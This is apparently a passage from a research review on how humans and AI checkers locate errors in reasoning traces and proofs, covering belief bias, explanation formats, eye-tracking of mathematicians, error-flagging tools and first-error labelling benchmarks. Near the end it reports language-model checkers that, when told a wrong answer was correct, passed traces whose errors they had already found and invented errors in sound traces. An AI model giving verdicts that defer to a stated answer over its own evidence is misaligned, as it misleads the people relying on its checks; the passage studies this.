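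The tasks also differ in whether people should rely on their prior beliefs. Participants in a syllogism experiment judge only whether the conclusion follows from the premises, so its truth is irrelevant. Park and colleagues asked about factual errors as well as logical ones, so an implausible conclusion was a good reason to suspect an error.

Even if people judge arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions equally well, believability could change their answers in at least two ways. They might demand less evidence of validity when the conclusion is believable, or a believable conclusion might make both valid and invalid arguments seem stronger. *Belief bias is response bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2019) compares these explanations and favours the first. Under either explanation, someone checking traces has more hits and more false alarms when the conclusion is unbelievable.

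Another of the 2010 syllogism experiments tested whether people's expectations about how common errors are affect how they judge written reasoning. Everyone judged abstract syllogisms, half of them valid, but the researchers told one group that 85% were valid and the other that only 15% were. The group told 85% rejected 21% of the valid arguments and 33% of the invalid ones, while the group told 15% rejected 45% and 69%. Expecting more errors therefore led people to reject far more arguments of both kinds. The same may have happened to the students in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, if they noticed how common errors were.

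### Confident and hedged wording

Park and colleagues also had GPT-4 change the tone of the traces without changing their content. Confident versions used words such as "definitely" and "clearly", hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and neutral versions expressed moderate confidence.

| Tone | Flagged, matching verdict | Flagged, opposed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 38.3% | 62.3% |
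| Confident | 31.2% | 52.0% |
| Hedged | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| Average of the three tones | 35.3% | 58.6% |

The tone figures mix hits with false alarms, so we can't tell from them alone how much each fell. The paper describes the figures as error detection averaged over omissions, contradictions and hallucinations, but the earlier results for those three types average 45.7% and 69.3%. Including clean traces lowers these averages to 35.3% and 58.8%, almost exactly the values in the last row.

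According to the paper's appendix, confident wording lowered the hit rate for every type of error, by up to 10 percentage points compared with neutral wording. That limit and the table together give a rough estimate of the change in false alarms. In the table, the average for opposed verdicts across the four kinds of trace fell by 10.3 points, which is a total of about 41 points. The three types of error account for at most 30 of those, so the false-alarm rate must have fallen by at least 11 points, and by more if the hit rate for any type of error fell by less than 10 (own calculation, which assumes that each tone had an equal share of every kind of trace).

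At that minimum, for example, the hit rate might have fallen from 73% to 63% and the false-alarm rate from 30% to 19%. These values reproduce the neutral and confident averages, and give a d' of 1.1 for neutral wording and 1.2 for confident wording. Confident wording could therefore have made people more reluctant to flag any trace with an opposed verdict, without making them worse at telling sound reasoning from faulty reasoning. They would still miss more errors, which would matter to someone relying on them to check the reasoning.

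For matching verdicts, most of the drop must have come from fewer hits, because the false-alarm rate started at only 4%. However, d' may not have fallen, because a small change in a very low false-alarm rate can change d' considerably.

The effect of tone is also less certain than the effect of the verdict. Park and colleagues report no significance tests. If a third of the participants saw each tone, the difference between neutral and confident wording has a p-value of about 0.2 for matching verdicts and 0.09 for opposed ones. The average of the two differences has a p-value of about 0.04 (own calculations).

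The paper also concludes that confident wording increases reliance and that hedging encourages better-calibrated judgements, but neither claim fits the averages. Compared with neutral wording, confident wording slightly lowered agreement and trust for both verdicts, and readers flagged slightly fewer traces when the wording was hedged.

### Arguments for and against an answer

If a plausible conclusion makes people less likely to object, one possible remedy is to present the case against it as well. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared this with several other kinds of explanation. High-school graduates judged a model's answers to problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow the explanations but usually not enough to solve the problems.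 They judged only whether the final answer was correct, and the mistakes were the model's own rather than injected.

Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model that shows its reasoning, and four of the answers were wrong. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were picked at random from a larger pool. Participants received $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

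Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw either the full trace, a short summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments. For d' and c in the table (own calculations), rejecting an answer counts as a flag, so a higher c means people were more reluctant to reject answers.

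| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

The figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Seeing traces increased people's acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and didn't change their acceptance of wrong answers. People judged 60.5% of the answers correctly when they saw traces, 60.4% when they saw both arguments, and 53.1% when they saw only the answer.

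The paper also states that only explanations that gave arguments for and against increased acceptance of right answers while reducing acceptance of wrong ones. However, summaries also did both, by smaller margins.

Compared with traces, two-sided arguments mainly made people more willing to reject an answer, whether it was right or wrong. People rejected 53% of wrong answers with two-sided arguments, compared with 46% with traces, and 32% of right answers, compared with 25%. Someone who wants to catch as many wrong answers as possible might prefer two-sided arguments, but these results aren't evidence that people were better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

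The experiment is also too small to rank the explanations. The 95% confidence interval for each d' is about ±0.36, even if we treat each person's answers as independent (own calculation). In the paper's regression, people were significantly more accurate with two-sided arguments than with only the answer (p = 0.032), but the raw difference is 7.3 percentage points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. Accuracy with two-sided arguments did not differ significantly from accuracy with traces (p = 0.93). One-sided arguments had the clearest disadvantage, since people accepted more wrong answers with them than with two-sided arguments (p = 0.017 in the regression).

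After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They called the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases and the trace in 56.5%, although the argument came from a different model told to defend the answer.

According to counts reconstructed from the paper's percentages, when people found a trace helpful, they rejected only 8 of 51 wrong answers and 7 of 62 right ones. When they didn't, they rejected 38 of 49 wrong answers and 18 of 38 right ones. An unconvincing trace may have made people doubt the answer, but they rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

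## How readers search for the wrong step

The experiments so far recorded readers' answers but not how they reached them. To study the search, researchers have asked people to describe how they check, recorded them thinking aloud and tracked their eyes as they read. Most of this research concerns mathematical proofs, which resemble traces in that each line should follow from earlier ones and a single faulty line can invalidate the argument. There is less evidence on traces themselves, and it comes mainly from a survey of nine people, a test of a checking tool and a few classrooms where students examined AI solutions.

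### Five ways of checking

People in these studies checked arguments in roughly five ways, each of which misses different kinds of errors. The examples in the table are invented and use the pencil problem, whose correct answer is 15 pencils per class.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redoing each calculation | 6 × 14 = 64 | 6 × 16 = 96, when the problem says 14 | The reader makes an arithmetic slip |
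| Comparing the final answer with one's own | Any error that changes the answer, but not its location | Errors that leave the answer at 15, or that the reader also makes | The reader's own answer is wrong |
| Testing whether a step follows from earlier ones | Step 2 ends with 64 pencils and step 3 starts with 84 | A false premise that later steps use consistently | A sound step skips working that the reader can't fill in |
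| Looking facts up, including in the problem | 16 pencils per box | A bad inference from true facts | The source describes something slightly different |
| Judging by plausibility | An answer of 1,500 pencils per class | An answer of 18 pencils per class | A correct method looks strange |

A reader who redid every calculation and checked every premise against the problem and the earlier steps would catch both kinds of error that Lim and colleagues injected. The proof studies suggest that few people are this systematic.

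### Students and mathematicians judging the same proofs

Selden and Selden (*Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, 2003) interviewed eight US undergraduates who were taking a first course on writing proofs. The students thought aloud while judging four short arguments for the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. Students from a previous year had written the arguments for a test, and only one was a valid proof. Another contained several errors, a third didn't justify its conclusion, and a fourth proved the converse, that n² is a multiple of 3 if n is.

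At first, the students rejected the faulty arguments in 10 of 24 judgements, accepted them in 8 and were unsure in 6. By the end of the interview, when they had to choose, they rejected them in 18 of 24. All eight students accepted the valid proof by then, up from five, so they caught more errors without raising more false alarms. The interviewer, who taught their course, never told them which arguments were valid but did ask questions to keep them thinking. The students may have taken these questions as a hint that an argument needed another look.

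Most of the errors students noticed were local, such as using n for two different numbers in one equation. At first, only two of the eight rejected the argument for the converse, and one student said she "liked it". Many also spent a long time on a line with four mistakes that had no effect on the rest of the argument. Under the first-error rule, that line is the wrong step, although correcting it would not make the proof valid.

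Two later studies reused the four arguments. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, gave them and some harder arguments to eight mathematicians. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, gave them and two others to 18 first-year students and 12 mathematicians at a British university. The table shows how many people accepted each argument. The 2003 figures are the students' final judgements.

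| Argument | Students, 2003 | Students, 2012 | Mathematicians, 2008 | Mathematicians, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proof | 8 of 8 | 11 of 18 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 12 |
| Several errors | 3 of 8 | 9 of 18 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 |
| Unjustified jump | 2 of 8 | 4 of 18 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 12 |
| Proof of the converse | 1 of 8 | 11 of 18 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 |

The students in 2012, who had no interviewer to prompt them, could barely tell good arguments from bad ones. They rejected the three arguments with clear mistakes, out of the six they judged, 48% of the time and the valid proof 39% of the time. These two rates give a d' of about 0.2 (own calculation). The mathematicians rejected the arguments with clear mistakes every time, but five of the 12 also rejected the valid proof.

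Some of those rejections were about presentation. One mathematician complained that the proof had most of the right ingredients in the wrong order. Inglis and Alcock consider the proof's validity open to dispute and do not score the answers as right or wrong, so the "false alarms" may include reasonable objections.

The mathematicians in Weber's study disagreed about the unjustified jump for a different reason. They didn't know whether the student's class had already proved the theorem needed to justify it. All eight saw that a standard theorem would fill the gap: a prime number that divides a product must divide one of its factors. Five rejected the argument, two accepted it and one declined to judge. Readers face the same difficulty when a step is missing from a trace.

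### How experts move through an argument

Seven of the eight mathematicians in Weber's study identified the method of proof and checked that its assumptions were legitimate before they checked individual lines. One rejected the argument for the converse as soon as he saw that it assumed the conclusion. Similarly, someone reading a trace can check whether the plan answers the question before checking any arithmetic. This could reveal that a solution to the pencil problem never subtracts the office's share.

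Even experts accepted most claims quickly. Weber counted 225 occasions when a mathematician read a claim that could be checked. The mathematicians accepted 122 at once without comment, rejected 20, couldn't decide on 6 and accepted the other 77 after some thought. For 48 of those 77, they reasoned from the properties of the numbers involved, though only 15 of these justifications came close to a full proof. In 19 cases they relied on examples, and twice a single example was enough.

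Testing a claim on examples is quick but can make a false claim look true. One argument in the 2012 study was meant to prove that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The claim holds for 5, 13, 17 and 25 but fails for 9, whose only prime factor is 3. All 12 mathematicians rejected the argument, but 8 of the 18 students accepted it.

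Experts' scrutiny also depends on who wrote the argument. Six of the eight experts Weber studied said they would check a student's proof differently from a mathematician's, and four were more likely to assume that a strange step was wrong if a student had written it. *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Weber and Mejía-Ramos, 2011) describes three reading strategies: trusting other mathematicians who have read the proof, reading line by line, and checking how the larger parts fit together. Someone who trusts a model as they would trust a colleague may likewise work hard to justify an odd step instead of flagging it. They would then raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer errors.

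Inglis and Alcock recorded readers' eye movements instead of relying on their accounts of how they read. Students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae, and mathematicians 45%. Both groups spent about six minutes on the formulae across all six proofs, but the mathematicians spent longer on the surrounding words, which carry most of the logic. The mathematicians also moved between lines about 50% more often than the students, mainly between neighbouring lines. In the argument about prime factors, which the researchers analysed in detail, mathematicians were especially likely to look back at the previous line and return when the new line needed justifying.

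This pattern suggests that the mathematicians were checking whether each step followed from the last. It doesn't establish that looking back made them more accurate, because they also knew far more mathematics. Eye movements don't show whether a reader managed to connect two lines. Participants also answered only "valid" or "invalid", so a student who rejected an argument may not have found the faulty line.

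### The dispute over skimming

Several mathematicians told Weber that they first skim a proof for its overall structure. Inglis and Alcock found no sign of this in readers' eye movements. On average, mathematicians first looked at the last line halfway through their reading time, and students two-thirds of the way through. One mathematician said afterwards that she typically scans a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements didn't fit that description.

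Inglis and Alcock offered three explanations. The mathematicians in Weber's study might have been describing how they read to understand a proof rather than to check it, the proofs in the eye-tracking study might have been too short to need skimming, or mathematicians might be mistaken about their own habits. Later evidence weakens the first two. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences between reading to check and reading to understand. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, tracked experts reading whole research papers and found no evidence of skimming there either.

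The 50% figure is an average, so some readings could still have begun with a quick skim. But people can check an argument's structure first without skimming it. Weber's mathematicians often recognized the method from the opening lines, which fits both his recordings and the eye-tracking data.

### Why long traces are harder to check

The proofs in these studies had at most about nine lines, while a model's reasoning on a hard problem can run to more than a hundred steps. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, ran an online survey of nine experienced users of reasoning models before building ReasonDiag, a tool for finding errors in long traces. Most were researchers or engineers, and eight said they inspected traces "sometimes" or "often". The participants read an example trace containing errors, looked for the faulty steps and tried to explain them.

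One reader started by asking whether the plan was reasonable, another by examining the key assumptions and results, and a third by looking for errors where the model repeated itself. Several found the trace too long and poorly organized. Some checked claims by searching the web or drawing on their own knowledge.

Four of the nine said they couldn't trace conclusions back to their premises. Models often try an approach, abandon it and return to an earlier idea, or jump to a claim without linking it to what came before. Suppose a model calculates 64 pencils, twenty steps later corrects the figure to 84, and then refers to "the total". The reader has to remember both figures and work out which applies. Comparing neighbouring lines, as the mathematicians did, doesn't help when the premise is dozens of steps away. A reader who misses the correction may also raise a false alarm about a later step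 that correctly uses 84.

The survey is useful for identifying these difficulties but not for measuring them. It used one trace and nine people, and the paper doesn't report how many of the errors the participants found.

### How ReasonDiag marks suspect steps

ReasonDiag automates two of the checks in the table, looking facts up and testing whether a step follows from earlier ones:

1. It splits the trace into sentences and uses a language model to identify which ones make checkable claims.
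2. For each checkable sentence, the model lists the earlier sentences that it depends on.
3. A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence. If the sources conflict or there are none, the tool flags a factual error.
4. The model translates the sentence and its premises into formal logic, and a program called a solver tests whether the sentence follows. Even a small unstated assumption triggers a flag.

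The display marks flagged steps in red and draws red arcs forward to the steps that depend on them. A step that looks correct but relies on a flagged one gets a red outline. Readers can click a flagged step to see the evidence against it or the premises it should follow from.

Chen and colleagues tested the detector on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, which ten people had labelled. Recall is the hit rate for sentences instead of whole traces, and precision is the share of flagged sentences that are faulty. Both figures are averages across the traces.

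| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 80.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5, asked whether each sentence is wrong | 65.8% | 43.2% |

ReasonDiag found more of the errors, but about seven in ten of its flags were on sound sentences. Precision varied from 5% to 79% between traces. The designers favoured recall because they thought a reader could dismiss a false flag more easily than find a missed error in a long trace.

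Propagated errors made up 44.48% of the false positives, meaning the tool flagged a sound step because it depended on another step the tool had wrongly flagged. In one trace, the fact-checker rejected a true statement about sums of consecutive integers because its search had found a related claim about something else. This mistake led the tool to flag 18 steps in a row. Without propagated false positives, precision would rise to roughly 44%, about the same as GPT-5's (own calculation, treating the average precision as if it applied to all the flags together).

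Chen and colleagues argue that these clusters cause readers little trouble, because readers can trace a run of flags back to the original one and check that step. That is true if the reader recognizes that the original flag was mistaken, but a reader who accepts it would distrust a long stretch of sound reasoning.

Sixteen people then tried the tool in online sessions of about 50 minutes, each examining two traces with errors. They gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. One participant, a mathematics student, worked backwards through a 97-step trace from the final answer, whose red outline showed that it depended on an error. She followed the links to a subtraction where the model had planned to borrow from the thousands digit but never reduced that digit. Another participant said that finding the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

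The paper concludes that ReasonDiag helps people find errors better than plain text does, but no participants used plain text for comparison. It also reports ratings rather than how many errors people located correctly. The sessions included no error-free traces, so they couldn't show whether the tool's many false flags led people to reject sound reasoning.

### Students checking AI solutions

A classroom exercise gives some idea of how well people find errors without such a tool. *VArsity* (2025) describes a power-engineering course in which 30 students looked for three errors that ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model, had made in one solution. Eleven students found all three, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. Together they found 56% of the errors (own calculation), although the course had taught them the subject. The results cover only a faulty solution, so they give no false-alarm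 rate.

Subject knowledge affects which checks a reader can make. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (2026), students' judgements depended largely on whether they could use physics and mathematics to examine the reasoning. The same paper cites concerns that fluent writing makes weak AI answers seem scientifically sound, especially to students with little prior knowledge. Students who can't test a step have to judge it mostly by how plausible it sounds.

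Solving the problem first might prepare people to check, but it can also mislead them. Only two of the students Selden and Selden interviewed had managed to prove the theorem before judging the arguments, and only they recognized that one argument proved the converse. But one of them also wrongly saw the converse in the argument with several errors, apparently because she had made that mistake in her own first attempt.

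*Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them* (Borse, Bralin and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing 24 groups of physics students to evaluate a model's solution. The groups first either solved a related problem themselves or critiqued an AI solution to it with the help of reflection questions. The paper presents the reflection questions as a way to improve students' critiques, but 24 groups is a small sample for comparing the two methods.

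### Knowing that something is wrong but not where

Readers can reject a faulty argument without finding its fault. Weber cites a 2005 study in which 13 mathematics students judged a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two of them did so for legitimate mathematical reasons. The students in Lim and colleagues' experiment also flagged far more errors than they located.

Comparing answers is especially likely to produce this result, because a mismatch doesn't show which step is wrong, or whether the mistake is the model's or the reader's. If the reader and the model each solve 90% of problems correctly, make errors independently, and never reach the same wrong answer, the model is wrong in only 53% of mismatches. This share falls as the model improves, because more of the mismatches come from the reader's own mistakes. It is 9% if the model solves 99% of problems and the reader still solves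 90% (own calculations).

Readers and models sometimes make the same mistake. One student in the power-engineering course solved the problem without looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer and didn't know how to proceed. ChatGPT's solution contained three errors, but comparing answers gave the student no reason to suspect any step.

When the answers do differ, comparing intermediate results can help locate the error, but only if the reader and the model used similar methods. For example, a reader of the pencil trace might calculate that each class gets one and a half boxes, or 21 pencils, minus its 6-pencil share of what the office keeps. This gives the correct answer, 15, but neither 21 nor 6 appears in the trace, so the reader would still have to check it step by step.

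## People labelling mistakes that models made themselves

Researchers who inject an error know which step is wrong, but when a model makes its own mistake, someone has to find it. Researchers usually ask experts to mark the first wrong step, then use those labels as the correct answers when scoring other readers. But the experts also have to find the mistake by reading the trace, and they often disagree about which step is wrong.

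### Why disagreement limits localization scores

Suppose that every errored trace has one true first-error step, and that a labeller finds it with probability a. If two labellers work independently and never make the same mistake, they name the same step only when both are right:

agreement = a²

If two labellers agree on half of the traces, each labeller's accuracy, a, is √0.5, or 71%. A reader who always found the true step would then match one labeller's answers 71% of the time, and a reader as accurate as the labellers would match them 50% of the time. A reader who matched them 60% of the time would have found the true step in about 85% of traces, because 0.60 / 0.71 = 0.85.

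Researchers can raise this limit by asking several people to label each trace and using the most common answer. This works if labellers overlook errors at random, but not if two steps are equally defensible as the first error, because a reader who picks the less popular one still loses the point. If labellers tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement makes the labels look more accurate than they are.

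### Near-perfect agreement on simple puzzles

Labellers can agree very closely when the task is simple. BIG-Bench Mistake, a 2023 dataset by Tyen and colleagues, contains 2,186 traces from PaLM 2 on five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects that people swap. People without special expertise labelled four of the five kinds, and a program labelled most of the fifth. The labellers judged each step in order and stopped at the first wrong one. At least three people read each trace, and the majority decided the label.

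The labellers' agreement on the four kinds of puzzle ranged from 0.979 to 0.998 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tyen and colleagues chose puzzles whose mistakes would be unambiguous. In one trace, the model sorts four words and leaves one out at the fourth step, which a reader can see by comparing the two lists. The traces were also short, averaging 5 to 12 steps depending on the kind of puzzle.

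PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in the same year, contains human labels for the steps of models' solutions to competition mathematics problems. Researchers have widely used it to train process reward models, which score reasoning steps. It is less useful for testing whether a reader can locate an error. According to Zheng and colleagues, the solutions in the later part of its test set all stop at the first wrong step, so a reader could locate the error just by picking the last step. They counted only 90 solutions as suitable for such a test.

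### Experts disagree more on harder problems

Zheng and colleagues recruited people with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics to label the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench. Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth expert read it, and then a fifth if there were still not three who gave the same answer. The researchers discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. The whole process eliminated about 30% of the solutions.

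The table shows how often the first three experts agreed on the solutions that remained.

| Source of the problems | Errored solutions | Error-free solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Even for grade-school problems, a third of the solutions with errors needed a fourth or fifth expert. Agreement is lower for solutions with errors partly because two experts can both see that something is wrong but name different steps. If the discarded solutions are included, the first three experts agreed on only about 46% of all the solutions they read (own calculation).

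The experts didn't have to solve the problems, but they hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions, which ordinary readers lack. Discarding the disputed cases makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably also leaves errors that are easier to locate than natural errors in general.

### The ProcessBench score

The ProcessBench score combines performance on errored and clean solutions. If L is overall localization and P is the share of clean solutions that the reader passes, then

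score = 2 × L × P / (L + P)

The score is the harmonic mean of L and P, which stays close to the lower of the two. A reader who locates 90% of errors but passes only 10% of clean solutions scores 18%, although the simple average is 50%. A reader who flags everything or passes everything scores 0. The proportion of solutions that contain errors doesn't affect the score, because the formula treats solutions with errors and clean solutions separately.

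The same formula gives the students in Lim and colleagues' experiment a score of 73% (own calculation), because they located 63.0% of the errors and passed 85.9% of the clean traces. The traces they read were shorter than those in ProcessBench and contained injected errors, so this score isn't comparable with models' scores on ProcessBench.

A reader who misses half of the errors and locates the rest has the same L as a reader who notices every error but names the wrong step half the time. The difference matters because the second reader, even when naming the wrong step, would still warn someone that the trace needs another look.

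Researchers still use the score, for example in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). They often call it F1, which more commonly means the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

### Stricter labels for olympiad proofs

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) used stronger models and harder problems. They collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Experts labelled all 1,860 steps and marked 780 of them as wrong.

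The work took more than 500 hours, including three rounds of review, which is about two and a half hours per solution, or 16 minutes per step (own calculation). The students who tested Zhou and colleagues' displays spent about a minute per solution, although their problems were far easier. Review can correct wrong labels, but reviewers who see someone else's label don't judge the step independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the label is right than agreement between people who labelled separately.

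Pandit and colleagues also defined errors more strictly. They counted a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake, so every later step in the recomputed pencil trace would count as wrong. They also counted claims without enough justification as wrong. In one proof, Claude Sonnet 4 split the problem into cases and dealt with only some of them, and the experts marked the step as incomplete. Yeadon and colleagues do not count an omitted proof as an error unless the trace goes on to claim something false, so under their rule the first error in the same solution could be at a different step.

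Models that did well on ProcessBench often did badly here. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score mathematical steps, fell from 78.3% to 37.3% on the same measure. The problems, solutions and labelling rules all differ between the datasets, so the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the drop.

### The first false step in hard physics solutions

Yeadon and colleagues used physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions for testing models. They kept questions that had no images, required an exact answer and needed several steps of physical reasoning. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a numbered solution to every question in the final set of 79, giving 237 traces.

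Even deciding whether the final answers were correct took some work. Of the 99 questions the researchers examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically meaningless. They corrected the reference answers to 14 of the questions they kept. They dropped other questions because more than one answer was defensible. One, about metal fatigue, depended on an assumed number of load cycles, for which two values are standard.

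Their rule for the first-error step is to choose the earliest numbered step where the model commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the trace's earlier reasoning. In the example they gave annotators, a problem says that an object starts at height R, but step 2 of the solution says 2R and later steps use that value. Step 7 contains a separate mistake that determines the final answer. The correct label is step 2. A false claim counts even if the model later corrects it or it has nothing to do with the answer.

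### How often the labellers agreed

Before the main study, six annotators watched a training video and independently labelled the same 18 traces. The table shows how often pairs of annotators agreed, alongside the agreement between human and AI labels in the main study.

| Judgement | Pairs of annotators, pilot | Human and AI labels, main study |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is correct | 93.0% | 95.6% |
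| Whether the trace contains an error | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Exact step of the first error | 43.4% | 51.4% |
| Step of the first error, within one step | 64.3% | – |

The annotators usually agreed that a trace was faulty but named the same step only 43.4% of the time. Their choices were exactly one step apart in about a fifth of the pairs and further apart in more than a third. The largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an idea that may not work. The researchers settled their rule for such passages after the pilot, so the 43.4% may underestimate agreement under the final rule.

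The pilot also included questions about the type of error and how coherent the trace was. The coherence judgements were nearly all the same, and three-quarters of the answers about error type fell into two categories. Yeadon and colleagues dropped both questions. Lim and colleagues had similar trouble with error types, as their students often classified errors differently from the researchers.

In the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 traces. Almost all of these had only one human reader, since 204 completed annotations covered 198 traces before exclusions. The main study therefore measures agreement between people and AI, and only the pilot measures agreement between people.

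The AI labels came from a debate in which Claude Opus 4.8 labelled every trace, GPT-5.5 challenged those labels, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also made its own labels separately, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing everything. One weakness is that GPT-5.5 had written a third of the solutions.

When a faulty step was marked in both the human and AI labels, it was the same step 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choices. By the earlier formula, the human and AI labellers would each have found the true step 72% of the time if they were equally accurate and never made the same mistake. The 51.4% is imprecise because it probably comes from only about 37 traces. The human, AI and final labels all matched on the faulty step in 19 traces, and 19 out of 37 is 51.4%. With 37 traces, the 95% confidence interval is 36% to 67% (own calculation).

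### Settling the disagreements

The lead author combined the two sets of labels. Where they differed, he judged the proposed labels without seeing whether a person or a model had written each one, though he consulted other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. This process produced the final label for 42 of the 237 traces. Hiding the source prevented him from simply favouring the human label, but it couldn't make his own choice of step more certain.

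Under the final labels, 130 traces reach the right answer with no faulty step, 83 reach a wrong answer, and 24 reach the right answer despite a faulty step. Adjudication decided the labels for 16 of those 24 traces (67%), compared with 26 of the other 213 (12%). The labels are therefore least certain for the traces that matter most for testing whether someone has checked the reasoning.

Most of these errors didn't undermine the answer, and only two of the 24 traces lacked a valid argument for it. One of those two answered a question about how a mute changes a violin's vibration, including whether the resonance frequency goes up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases. The frequency actually falls because the mute adds mass. Since the model's answer was right, a reader who knew the correct answer would have no reason to suspect this step.

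Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that the people and models who labelled the traces could see the reference answers, which may have led them to miss subtle errors in traces with correct answers. If so, some of the 130 traces labelled "clean" contain errors, and some apparent false alarms correctly flag them.

### Machine checkers with and without the answer

The researchers used the labels to test eight language models as checkers. Their results show how much a known answer can distort a test of error-finding, but not how well people would do. A checker that guesses has a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

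| What the checker saw | Balanced accuracy | Overall localization |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, with later steps hidden | 0.614 | 19.6% |
| The whole trace | 0.637 | 26.1% |
| The trace and an answer described as unverified | 0.712 | 29.1% |
| The trace and an answer described as correct | 0.796 | 37.9% |
| The trace, then the correct answer after a first verdict | 0.783 | 41.8% |

Fable 5, an Anthropic model, was the best checker that wasn't given the answer. It flagged 72.6% of the traces with errors and 3.9% of the clean ones, which gives a d' of about 2.4 (own calculation). The researchers had accidentally consulted it on about three disputed labels, too few to explain its lead.

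Checkers detected errors much better when they saw the correct answer, but mostly because they could compare it with the trace's answer. Their hit rate rose by 30 percentage points on traces with a wrong answer. On the 24 traces with a correct answer and a faulty step, it fell from about 52% to 44%, a drop that could be due to chance. A program that flagged every trace whose answer differed from the correct one, without reading the reasoning, would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888, higher than the checkers' average.

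Localization improved too, but largely because the checkers flagged more errored traces. Among the errored traces they flagged, the share they localized correctly rose only from about 42% to 45% (own calculation). With the answer, they flagged a step after the true first error in 35% of errored traces, up from 21%. They may have worked backwards from the wrong conclusion and stopped at a later mistake.

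Uncertain labels explain some of the low localization scores. On the 19 traces where all the labels agreed, the checkers located 38.2% of errors without the answer and 63.2% with it. But labellers tend to agree on the more obvious errors, so these figures are higher partly because the traces are easier, and they don't measure how well the checkers would do on the full set with perfect labels.

### False answers presented as correct

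To test whether the checkers were judging the reasoning or the answer, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of them 82 traces that ended in a wrong answer and told them that this answer was known to be correct. The share of these traces that the checkers flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they saw the true reference answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they saw no reference answer.

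The false answer even led checkers to pass traces whose first error they had correctly identified without it. In 177 cases, a checker had identified the exact first error when it saw only the trace. It passed the trace in 98 of those cases when given the false answer, compared with 2 when given the true one.

The reverse also happened when the researchers took 50 clean traces and presented another model's wrong answer as the correct one. The share that the checkers flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the checker placed the nonexistent error at a step in the middle of the reasoning rather than in the conclusion.

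Being better at finding errors didn't stop a checker from being misled by a wrong reference answer. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong-answer traces when it saw no reference answer, but only 19% when it was told that the wrong answer was correct.

The checkers' responses may have been rational, since it is reasonable to trust an answer described as known to be correct. The results also matter for human labelling because the experts who labelled ProcessBench and Hard2Verify had reference solutions. If a reference is wrong, labellers might overlook a real error or find fault with a sound step. Park and colleagues found that what people flag depends on whether they accept the conclusion, but the experiment with false answers tested only models, so it doesn't show how strongly a wrong reference would affect an expert.

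### Why "first error" is hard to apply to long traces

The solutions in these datasets are much shorter than the reasoning that many models now produce before they answer. In the physics study, the median wrong-answer trace had 12.5 steps. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, counted an average of 456 steps when QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, worked on competition mathematics problems. Their steps are sentences or parts of sentences, so the two counts use different units. Long traces also contain abandoned attempts, doubts and corrections that written solutions leave out.

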